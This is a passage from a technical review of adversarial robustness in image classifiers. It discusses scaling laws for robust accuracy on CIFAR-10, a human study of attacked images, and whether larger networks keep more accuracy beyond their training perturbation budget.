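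Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a theoretical reason why data might matter more than model size. They construct problems in which each example has many large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary lookup table over the large features determines the label, and the tiny feature has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can predict the label from the tiny feature alone, but a robust one has to learn the table because an attacker can erase the tiny feature.

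With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The labels of the rest are independent coin flips, so no network trained on this set, whatever its size, can average more than about 50.6% accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Real images are far less arbitrary than this. But Prach and Lampert also report that their architectures could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly and still failed on test images, which suggests a shortage of data rather than capacity. Their networks have provable guarantees under the ℓ2 norm and use a method other than adversarial training, so the result supports the sceptics only indirectly.

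### The best size for a given amount of compute

Under the scaling law, a larger network always has lower loss when the dataset is fixed. But if compute is fixed instead, a larger network has to train on fewer images, and beyond a certain size the loss goes up.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs. The usual figure for language models is 6 × N × D. The constant is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because every training step includes a ten-step attack. At the best size, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more images, which means

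$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with a total budget of F FLOPs gives the compute-optimal size:

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{F}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Since α and β are almost equal, the exponent is close to one half. With ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as many images.

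By this standard, the WRN-70-16 that scored 70.69% was too large. It had 267 million parameters and processed about 100 million images. For the same compute, the formula with the rounded constants gives roughly 90 million parameters and 290 million images. The team trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters with that compute, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger network. But the smaller network also learned from a larger and slightly better collection of synthetic images, so size was not the only difference.

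Their largest run trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, counting repeats, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. It used about seven times the compute of the WRN-82-8 and scored 2.1 points higher. As a power law, that gain has an exponent of about 0.015, not far from the 0.01 of Debenedetti and colleagues, even though the data were much better.

A network half the optimal size takes only about 10% more compute to train to the same loss, so an operator can have a smaller, faster network for little extra training.

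### The plateau and the 10³⁰ estimate

The last row of the table above shows the predicted plateau, near 90%. Reaching it would take unlimited images of perfect quality. With the best generator in the study, the plateau is about 84%.

Both ceilings are extrapolated far beyond the data. The predicted loss for the largest network on 100 million of the best images is 0.73, and the plateau is at 0.48. For the ceilings to be right, the linear relation between loss and accuracy must also hold across that gap. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a version of the law that treats image quality differently, and its plateau of 0.52 converts to about 87% accuracy. The existence of a plateau is partly an assumption, because the formula includes a constant minimum loss and the fit determines only its value.

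From the main version of the law, the team estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. This is around 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs, and some 700 million times the compute of the WRN-94-16 run. The team estimated human performance at 90.46%, slightly above the 89.8% plateau that the law's rounded constants give. Because the two are so close, a small change in the fitted plateau can change the required compute by orders of magnitude or make human performance unreachable.

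The scaling law implies that reaching 80% accuracy under PGD-40 would take about 5,000 times the compute of the WRN-94-16 run with images from the best generator in the study, but only about four times with perfect images. The second figure relies on extrapolating the effect of image quality to an FID of zero, which nobody has tested. Still, it suggests that better training images would help far more than additional hardware.

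### Adversarial images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the formula or could mean that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high.

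The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were still valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, apparently because the attack had added recognisable features of another object. The other invalid images were too unclear to identify. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

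The 90.46% figure for human performance comes from the same exercise. The team assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, then added the average number that people got right among the other 2,629. The result is close to the predicted plateau, which the team takes as support for the scaling law.

The agreement could well be a coincidence. The attack optimised these images against one network, not against the raters, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness in the sense of R(ε). A different network would have produced different images and perhaps a different human score. Three colleagues who know CIFAR-10 well are also a very small and unusual sample.

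Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's errors. They make up 7.3% of the test set, while the network got 26.3% wrong. The other 19 points come from images that at least some raters could still recognise, so classifiers could improve a lot before reaching the supposed human limit.

Shared mistakes also do not show that robust networks see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images to make pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time. The design forces that average, because one classifier in each pair has to be wrong whenever the other is right, but notably none of the four stood out. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust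 models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### The CIFAR-10 record and the forecast

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow since these laws appeared. RobustBench still ranks the WRN-94-16 first, at 73.71%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard, none published after 2024.

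One entry, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), has a higher AutoAttack score. It took the finished WRN-94-16 and inserted an operation before each activation function that replaces feature values near their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could use, and it raised AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28% with no further training. But the operation is flat around the average, so it also blocks the gradients that PGD needs. An attack that substitutes an approximate gradient there lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score, and RobustBench ranks the entry second.

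The highest result that still stands comes from a vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-L/2 with 302 million parameters and 2 × 2 pixel patches. It reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the WRN-94-16, which had a comparable number of parameters and an equally long training run. The ViT was trained on fewer synthetic images than the WRN-94-16, and they were of slightly lower quality.

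Their smaller runs allow a comparison between a larger network and a longer run:

| Network | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (302 million) | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

A training step takes a little over three times as long for the L model as for the B model, so the runs in the two middle rows used about the same computing time. Training the smaller network for longer did at least as well as training the larger one, which is consistent with the scaling law. The run in the last row used about 16 times the computing time of the first and scored 3.7 points higher.

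For a wide ResNet with the size and training length of the WRN-94-16, the law predicts 73.6% under PGD-40, or roughly 72.6% under AutoAttack. The actual result of 73.71% is about a point higher, perhaps because the team mixed some real images into the training set. The same calculation for a wide ResNet matched to the ViT-L/2 gives about 72%, so the transformer scored around 3 points above the forecast. A change of architecture can evidently shift the curve, and the fitted constants apply only to wide ResNets. The record is still about 9 points below the law's ceiling for current synthetic images, and a 3-point shift does not undermine the larger claim that gains are slow.

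### One small dataset and one budget

However, both laws describe 32 × 32 images in ten classes, and other datasets may scale differently. ImageNet offers some evidence of this. AdvXL gained 11.4 points over the previous record there with about 15 times the compute, while an exponent of 0.01 would have predicted a gain of less than 2. But AdvXL also changed the training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute any better than the CIFAR-10 comparisons do. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend repeating their analysis with vision transformers on ImageNet.

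The restriction to one budget matters more for the question of larger perturbations. Both laws describe only R(8/255), a single point on the robustness curve. They predict how accuracy at that point changes with scale, but not how steeply the curve falls beyond it. Two networks could both have 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 45% and 25% at 16/255. They would look identical in either study, although one retains 61% of its accuracy at twice the training budget and the other 34%.

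The plateau also limits accuracy at larger budgets. If accuracy cannot exceed 90% at 8/255, it cannot exceed 90% at 16/255 either, and the true limit there is probably lower because larger changes spoil more images. But the plateau does not determine how much accuracy a network keeps as the budget grows. A network at the plateau could lose almost none of its accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255, or almost all of it. Slow gains at the training budget therefore do not show whether large networks do much better than small ones at larger budgets or no better at all.

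## The view that larger networks fit the attack they were trained on

Some results suggest that extra capacity can make a network less robust, whereas optimists and sceptics about scale agree that it helps or at worst makes little difference. A large network can memorise individual training images, and it may also learn the particular perturbations used in training. It could then do worse than a small network against perturbations of a different size or type. In the earlier example, its margin would stay nearly flat up to the training budget and fall sharply just beyond it.

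### Nine types of attack and two scores

The main evidence comes from *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which tested CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types limit the perturbation by its ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. StAdv and elastic attacks move pixels around, ReColor shifts colours, and two types alter the image in its JPEG-compressed form. The last type limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a trained network and meant to match human perception. The ℓ∞ budgets run from 1.3/255 to 25.5/255, and 14 of the 20 are above the usual training budget of 8/255.

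A plain average over such different attacks would depend heavily on how hard each one happens to be. The competitiveness ratio (CR) corrects for this by comparing a network h, on each attack P, with a specialist trained on exactly that attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h) = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here K is the set of 180 attacks plus the clean images, and acc\* is the specialist's accuracy. The specialist is always a ResNet-18, a small residual network. Suppose the specialists reach 50%, 25% and 60% on three attacks, and the tested network reaches 52%, 20% and 15%. The three ratios are 104, 80 and 25, and the CR is their average, about 70. A second version uses the lowest ratio, here 25, instead of the average.

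The stability constant (SC) measures how abruptly accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) is the error rate of the specialist for attack P. The constant is

$$\mathrm{SC}(h) = \max \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

where P₁ is an attack covered by the network's training, P₂ is any other attack, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. If a network has 52% accuracy on its training attack, with difficulty 50, and 30% on an unseen attack with difficulty 52, this pair gives 22/2 = 11. A lower constant is better.

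The constant is fragile, though. It ranges from 1,801 to 2,310 for the four ℓ∞-trained networks on the benchmark's leaderboard. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a value of 1,801 requires a pair of attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.06 points, or about six of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Retraining the specialists could change such a value severalfold. The competitiveness ratio does not have this weakness and deserves more weight.

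### The experiment with four ResNets

To isolate the effect of size, Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with the same settings, three times each. The number in the name is the number of layers. They repeated the experiment with four kinds of adversarial training:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Competitiveness ratio | Stability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
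| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Much higher for ResNet-101 | Better for the smaller networks | Better for the smaller networks |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | – | Better for the smaller networks | Better for the smaller networks |
| LPIPS, 0.5 | Generally higher for the smaller networks | Generally better for the smaller networks | Better on average for the smaller networks |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | – | Better for the smaller networks | No clear trend |

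The smaller networks here are ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Every network is compared with the same specialists, so a lower competitiveness ratio means lower accuracy across the attacks, after weighting for difficulty. The larger networks therefore did worse in absolute terms, which is a stronger result than if they had kept only part of their extra robustness. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more likely to overfit to the attack types seen in training.

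Poor training could also explain the LPIPS results. If the larger networks were worse even on clean images, their training probably went wrong in general, which would be enough to explain their weakness against unseen attacks. This explanation does not fit the ℓ∞-trained networks, where ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy but still a lower competitiveness ratio.

Another problem with the comparison is that the four networks differ in block type as well as size. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 stack simple blocks of two convolutions, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use "bottleneck" blocks, which shrink the number of channels and expand it again. The networks have roughly 11, 21, 24 and 43 million parameters, so ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are almost the same size. A gap between the first two networks and the last two could come from the type of block as easily as from the number of parameters.

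The larger networks did not do worse against every attack. Among the LPIPS-trained networks, the larger ones tended to have better worst-case ratios against StAdv and ReColor. The leaderboard's three best networks by average competitiveness ratio are all WRN-28-10s, which are larger than the ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s they are compared with, although their training methods also differ.

The size experiment used 10-step PGD for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The weakness of this attack could explain the result only if it overestimated the robustness of the smaller networks more. If PGD failed more often on the larger networks, their real disadvantage would be greater than the measured one. The mix of conditions matters more for the question of larger budgets. Only 14 of the 181 conditions in the average are ℓ∞ attacks above 8/255, so a network could have a low ratio and still be robust at 16/255.

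### Why a wider network can be less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) suggest a possible mechanism in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They point out that an image counts as robust when the network classifies the clean image correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right. A network that gives the same answer to every image therefore has perfect stability, even though it is useless as a classifier.

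Adversarial training balances the two conditions. In their formulation, it minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalises the extra loss an attacker can cause. Setting λ to 1 gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES uses a similar penalty. Researchers have usually tuned λ on a small network and reused that value for larger ones.

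Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked them with PGD-20 at the training budget of 8/255. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable | Robust | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |
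| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 15.6% |

With λ fixed at 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network is no more robust than the one half as wide. The fall in stability is less worrying than it looks because it reflects fewer stable mistakes. Between widths 1 and 10, the share of stable images drops by 2 points, while the share that the network gets stably wrong drops by more than 8, so the share it gets stably right rises. Of the images each network classified correctly when clean, the wide network still classified 64% correctly under attack, compared with 63% for the narrow one.

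The effect was harmful in plain adversarial training with λ = 1, where the surviving share fell from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 10 because clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by only 2. The ResNet-101 trained by Dai and colleagues similarly gained clean accuracy without becoming robust to more attacks. They used the same training settings for every size, so their larger networks may have needed a stronger penalty.

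### The theory behind the fall in stability

Wu and colleagues trace the effect to the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere within the budget. They proved that this slope is at most of order √(mH) for a fully connected network with H layers of m units each, if the weights stay close to their random starting values. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles this limit. Their estimates of the slope during real adversarial training were also generally larger for wider networks.

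The theorem gives only an upper limit, however, and a wide network may be far smoother than the limit allows. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived a tighter one for an average kind of sensitivity, measured with random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. With a common initialisation and o output classes, it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 m}{o}}\;e^{-m/H^3} + 1$$

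As width increases, the square root dominates at first, so the limit rises. It peaks at m = H³/2, which is 500 units for a ten-layer network, and then falls towards a constant. Experiments with fully connected networks on handwritten digits showed the same rise and fall. If worst-case sensitivity behaves similarly, widening a network would be harmful only up to a certain width. The result would then also be easier to reconcile with Bubeck and Sellke's law that smoothness requires many parameters.

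Robustness also depends on where the extra width is added. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that narrowing the last of the three stages of a WRN-34-10 can improve its robustness, while narrowing either of the first two harms it. Widening all three stages therefore adds capacity that helps in the first two but can hurt in the last.

### Stronger regularisation for wider networks

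The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to raise λ with width. The best value was 9 at width 1 and 18 at width 10, three times the usual setting of 6. Finding it by trial took 192 GPU hours for the widest network, so they developed a method that adjusts λ automatically, called Width Adjusted Regularization:

1. Tune λ on a very narrow network, and record the ratio of the clean loss to the robustness penalty at the end of training.
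2. Train the wide network, computing the same ratio at each step.
3. If the ratio is below the recorded value, the penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, so raise λ. If it is above, lower λ.

For the width-10 network, this gave a λ of 16.4 and 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, including the time spent tuning the narrow network. The improvement also held under AutoAttack, where a WRN-34-10 reached 54.7%, up from 53.1% for the original TRADES network. With extra unlabelled images, doubling the width of a WRN-28-10 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.0% to 61.8%.

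Greater width therefore still helped at the training budget once the penalty was strong enough. None of these CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget above 8/255, and a λ chosen for the best accuracy at 8/255 may not give the best accuracy at 16/255.

### Unseen attacks on larger networks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) covered bigger networks in a later benchmark, *OODRobustBench*. They evaluated 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, and avoided the weakness of PGD by using an attack whose results on the training threat are on average within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. They also tested each model on six unseen attacks: a larger budget in the training norm, a different norm, two LPIPS attacks, StAdv and ReColor. For ℓ∞-trained networks, the larger budget was 12/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet.

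Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to unseen ones along a roughly straight line, though the fit is poor for some attacks. Li and colleagues found that scaling up a model raised its accuracy on unseen attacks but left it far below what the line predicted from its gain on the training attack. Their published results for individual models are more mixed:

| Network | Training attack | Unseen attacks (mean) | Ratio |
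|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 67.3% | 35.2% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 35.8% | 51% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 49.5% | 25.3% | 51% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 57.8% | 28.0% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-S | 51.7% | 25.0% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.8% | 30.1% | 51% |
| ImageNet, Swin-S | 52.1% | 24.7% | 47% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.8% | 29.9% | 50% |

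In all four pairs, the larger network is more accurate on unseen attacks, which contradicts the idea that size lowers this accuracy. The first two pairs are consistent with a weaker claim, that most of the gain from size is specific to the training attack. The ConvNeXts with a ConvStem gained 8.4 points on that attack and 2.7 on the others. But in the last two pairs, which come from another team, the ratio rises with size, so the training recipe evidently affects the comparison.

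These averages also mix larger budgets with other kinds of attack. Across the models, robustness at the training budget correlated strongly with robustness at a larger budget in the same norm. On CIFAR-10, it hardly correlated with robustness to StAdv, which moves pixels, or to one of the LPIPS attacks. A network that improves at 12/255 but not against StAdv will therefore have a disappointing average.

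### Predictions for a billion parameters

If larger networks fit their training attack more closely, retention (the share of robust accuracy kept at a bigger budget) should fall with size, even when accuracy at the training budget rises. AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g allow a clean test because their training matched. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 is 69.8% and 71.0%. If the ViT-H had 40% at 8/255, for example, the ViT-g would need more than 40.7% to have the higher retention. The milder version of the view predicts that the ViT-g would have less than 40.7%. The stronger version, in which greater size lowers accuracy at the bigger budget, predicts less than 40%.

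A test on 5,000 images, the usual number for ImageNet, could not reliably distinguish these, because each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. Using the full validation set of 50,000 images would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points. Comparing with a much smaller model trained on the same data would be better still, because the predicted differences would be larger.

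AdvXL's ℓ2 and ℓ1 results count against the view, since its lead over earlier models was larger under those unseen norms than under ℓ∞. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports that larger networks better resist distortions that no attacker has optimised. The average success rate of random perturbations, masks and image corruptions falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But a network could resist random distortions and still be fitted to one gradient attack, so this trend is much weaker evidence against the view than a test at a larger ℓ∞ budget would be.

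## Do larger models keep more accuracy above the training budget?

A large network's accuracy should fall gradually beyond the training budget if the optimistic view is right, and drop sharply just past it if large networks fit their training attack. Testing this requires accuracy figures for the same network at several budgets, which few studies publish. Mądry and colleagues plotted such curves in 2017, but for only one adversarially trained network per dataset, so they could not compare sizes.

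### One ConvNeXt from 0 to 8/255

Singh and colleagues trained a fairly large ImageNet network, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem and 89 million parameters, at a budget of 4/255. They then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images at four budgets, up to twice the training budget.

| Budget | Accuracy | Points lost since the previous budget | Share kept since the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
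| 0 (clean) | 75.9% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 66.9% | 9.0 | 88% |
| 4/255 (training budget) | 56.1% | 10.8 | 84% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% | 12.3 | 78% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 13.4 | 69% |

Retention at twice the training budget is 54% (30.4/56.1). The decline steepens gradually as the budget grows. The accuracy lost per step increases by 1.8 points before the training budget, by 1.5 points just after it, and by 1.1 points in the last step. Each increase has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so they are consistent with a steady curve.

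The column of points lost is also a histogram of d(x), the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified point that AutoAttack can find. It shows no cluster of images with d(x) just above 4/255, at least in bins of 2/255. A network fitted closely to its training budget should have such a cluster. This is good evidence against a sharp drop in this network, but a smaller ConvNeXt might have an equally smooth curve.

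The resolution of the test images also affects retention. The network was trained at 224 × 224 pixels. At 320 × 320, its accuracy at 4/255 was about the same (56.6%), but its accuracy at 8/255 fell to 27.9%, so retention dropped to 49%. At 192 × 192, the two accuracies were 53.0% and 29.5%, a retention of 56%. Larger images help the network recognise objects, but they also give the attacker more values to change, and the second effect grows faster with the budget. Retention therefore varied by 6 points with no change to the parameters. Comparisons between model sizes have to use the same resolution, which matters for AdvXL's billion-parameter ViT-g because its training ended at 336 × 336.

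### Comparison with networks trained at 8/255

Singh and colleagues also list networks trained for the larger budget of 8/255. They fine-tuned their own models at this budget for 25 epochs, starting from the versions trained at 4/255. The other networks were trained at 8/255 from scratch. XCiT is a transformer whose attention works across feature channels instead of image patches.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
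|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 8/255 | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S | 26 | 8/255 | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 23 | 4/255, then 8/255 | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| XCiT-L | 104 | 8/255 | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 29 | 4/255, then 8/255 | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 89 | 4/255 only | 75.9% | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 89 | 4/255, then 8/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% |

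The ConvNeXt-B trained only on perturbations up to 4/255 does about as well at 8/255 as the ConvNeXt-T fine-tuned at that budget, and it is 7 points more accurate on clean images. Someone who needs moderate robustness at 8/255 could therefore use a network three times as large instead of training at the larger budget.

Size is not the whole explanation, though. The same ConvNeXt-B also beats XCiT-L, which has more parameters and was trained at 8/255. Those two networks differ in architecture and training. Even the two ConvNeXts had different schedules, as the T model was trained for 300 epochs at 4/255 and the B model for 250.

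A high accuracy at 8/255 also doesn't imply high retention, because ConvNeXt-B started from a higher accuracy at 4/255. Fine-tuning raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy at 8/255 by 2.8 points. If it raised ConvNeXt-T's by the same amount, the smaller network's accuracy was roughly 26.8% before fine-tuning. That is about 54% of its 49.5% accuracy at 4/255, the same retention as ConvNeXt-B. The larger network's lead would have shrunk from 6.7 points at 4/255 to 3.6 at 8/255, in proportion to the accuracies. But fine-tuning might have helped the smaller network by 1 point or by 4, so its retention could be anywhere from 52% to 58%. The estimate rules out a large effect of size on retention in either direction, but not a small one.

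### Robustness curves for several sizes on ImageNet

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, directly compared several model sizes. Their benchmark covers 55 ImageNet models, including ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins that they trained against a 3-step attack at 4/255. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest budget at which AutoAttack succeeds. That budget is an estimate of d(x) for the image, and the estimates for all the images give a complete robustness curve for each model.

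The next table compares the smallest and largest adversarially trained network in each family. The XCiTs come from another team.

| Pair | Lead on clean images | Lead under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Share of clean accuracy left at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | 5.4 points | 12.6 points | 51% and 65% |
| ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-L | 1.5 | 5.8 | 70% and 76% |
| ViT-S and ViT-B | 4.0 | 6.0 | 62% and 67% |
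| XCiT-S and XCiT-L | 1.3 | 6.5 | 58% and 65% |
| Swin-S and Swin-L | 3.1 | 6.7 | 73% and 78% |

The larger network's lead grows between 0 and 4/255 in all five families, so its accuracy falls more slowly within the training budget. However, adversarial training optimizes for robustness within that budget, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly accuracy falls beyond 4/255.

Above 4/255, Liu and colleagues show the ℓ∞ results as plotted curves without tabulating them. They describe the curves of adversarially trained networks with similar architectures as parallel. Parallel curves would mean higher retention for the larger network. Let s be the smaller network's accuracy at the training budget, r its retention at some larger budget, and Δ the larger network's lead. If the lead stays the same as the budget grows, then

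$$\text{difference in retention} = \frac{rs+\Delta}{s+\Delta} - r = \frac{\Delta(1-r)}{s+\Delta}$$

ConvNeXt-S has 54.3% accuracy at 4/255 and ConvNeXt-L has 60.1%, a lead of 5.8 points. If ConvNeXt-S kept half of that accuracy at 8/255 and the lead stayed at 5.8 points, ConvNeXt-L would keep about 55% of its accuracy.

But the curves only look parallel on the plots, and may not be exactly so. If both networks kept 50% of their accuracy, the larger one's lead would shrink from 5.8 points to 2.9, a change that is hard to see on a plot that runs up to 80%. The sample of 1,000 images adds an error of about a point. The curves therefore suggest, but don't establish, that larger networks keep a slightly larger share of their accuracy. They are stronger evidence against a reversal, since a large network that collapsed just past 4/255 would cross below the smaller one.

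Liu and colleagues also found nearly parallel curves for networks of the same size trained in different ways. Better data augmentation and related changes raised a Swin-S's accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6% at 4/255. So a lead at the training budget seems to persist at somewhat larger budgets, whether it comes from size or better training.

By contrast, a difference in training budget changed which of two similarly sized networks was more accurate at 4/255 and at 8/255. When tested at 4/255, the ResNet-152 trained at that budget had 46.7% accuracy, compared with 41.0% for a ResNet-152 trained at a larger budget with added layers that smooth its internal features. At 8/255, the network trained at the larger budget was more accurate. The study's main text gives that larger budget as 16/255 and an appendix gives it as 8/255, but both are above 4/255.

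Comparisons between model families are less reliable than those within one. Reznik and colleagues point out that the ResNet-101 in the same collection was trained with a shorter schedule and a different optimiser than the ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin. The same was true of the other ResNets that Liu and colleagues trained.

### Doubling the budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives AutoAttack results at 8/255 and 16/255 for networks of three sizes. Its main baseline is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

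| Dataset | Network | Parameters (millions) | 8/255 | 16/255 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 11 | 49.9% | 19.2% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 21 | 52.4% | 19.7% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 46 | 56.2% | 23.1% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 11 | 25.3% | 8.3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 46 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 36% |

On CIFAR-10, the WRN-34-10 leads the ResNet-18 by 6.3 points at 8/255 and by 3.9 at 16/255. If both networks had kept the same share of their 8/255 accuracy, the lead would have fallen to 2.4 points. The WRN-34-10 therefore keeps a somewhat larger share, although it loses more points. The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar, with a lead of 4.2 points at 8/255 and 2.3 at 16/255.

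ResNet-34 does not fit this trend. It leads ResNet-18 by 2.6 points at 8/255 but by only 0.5 at 16/255, so its retention is about a point lower, which is within sampling error. These two networks give the cleanest comparison in the table because they have the same type of block and differ mainly in depth, and doubling the parameters did not improve retention.

The difference between ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 is about 2.5 times its standard error on each dataset. Training may account for part of it. On CIFAR-10 the wide network trained for 200 epochs and the ResNets for 110, although on CIFAR-100 both networks trained for 110. The training budgets are also not entirely clear, because Addepalli and colleagues tried several for their baselines and report the best results. The best budget for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 8/255. The CIFAR-10 WRN-34-10 matches the accuracy of a public RobustBench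 entry, so it very probably trained at 8/255 too. If another baseline trained at a larger budget, its ratio would not measure how much accuracy it keeps above its training budget.

Some of the accuracy lost at 16/255 comes from images that no longer show their original class. In a human study, Bartoldson and colleagues found such images even at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues show that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, so they also tested at 16/255 with Square Attack and RayS, two attacks that use no gradients and usually leave the object recognisable. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.2% for the ResNet-18, 27.7% for the ResNet-34 and 30.9% for the WRN-34-10. These figures are much higher than under AutoAttack, but the larger models' leads over the ResNet-18 are almost the same, so altered images don't explain the differences between model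 sizes.

All of these networks are small by current standards. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested larger ones in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Their 12 combinations of depth and width ranged from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20, which has roughly seven times as many parameters. They attacked each network with two forms of Auto-PGD and a third gradient attack aimed at the wrong classes. Under these attacks, the largest network was 2.4 points more accurate than the smallest when trained without extra data (53.2% against 50.8%) and 2.7 points more accurate when trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images (61.1% against 58.4%). Every test used the training budget of 8/255, so these experiments don't show whether larger networks keep more of their accuracy above it.

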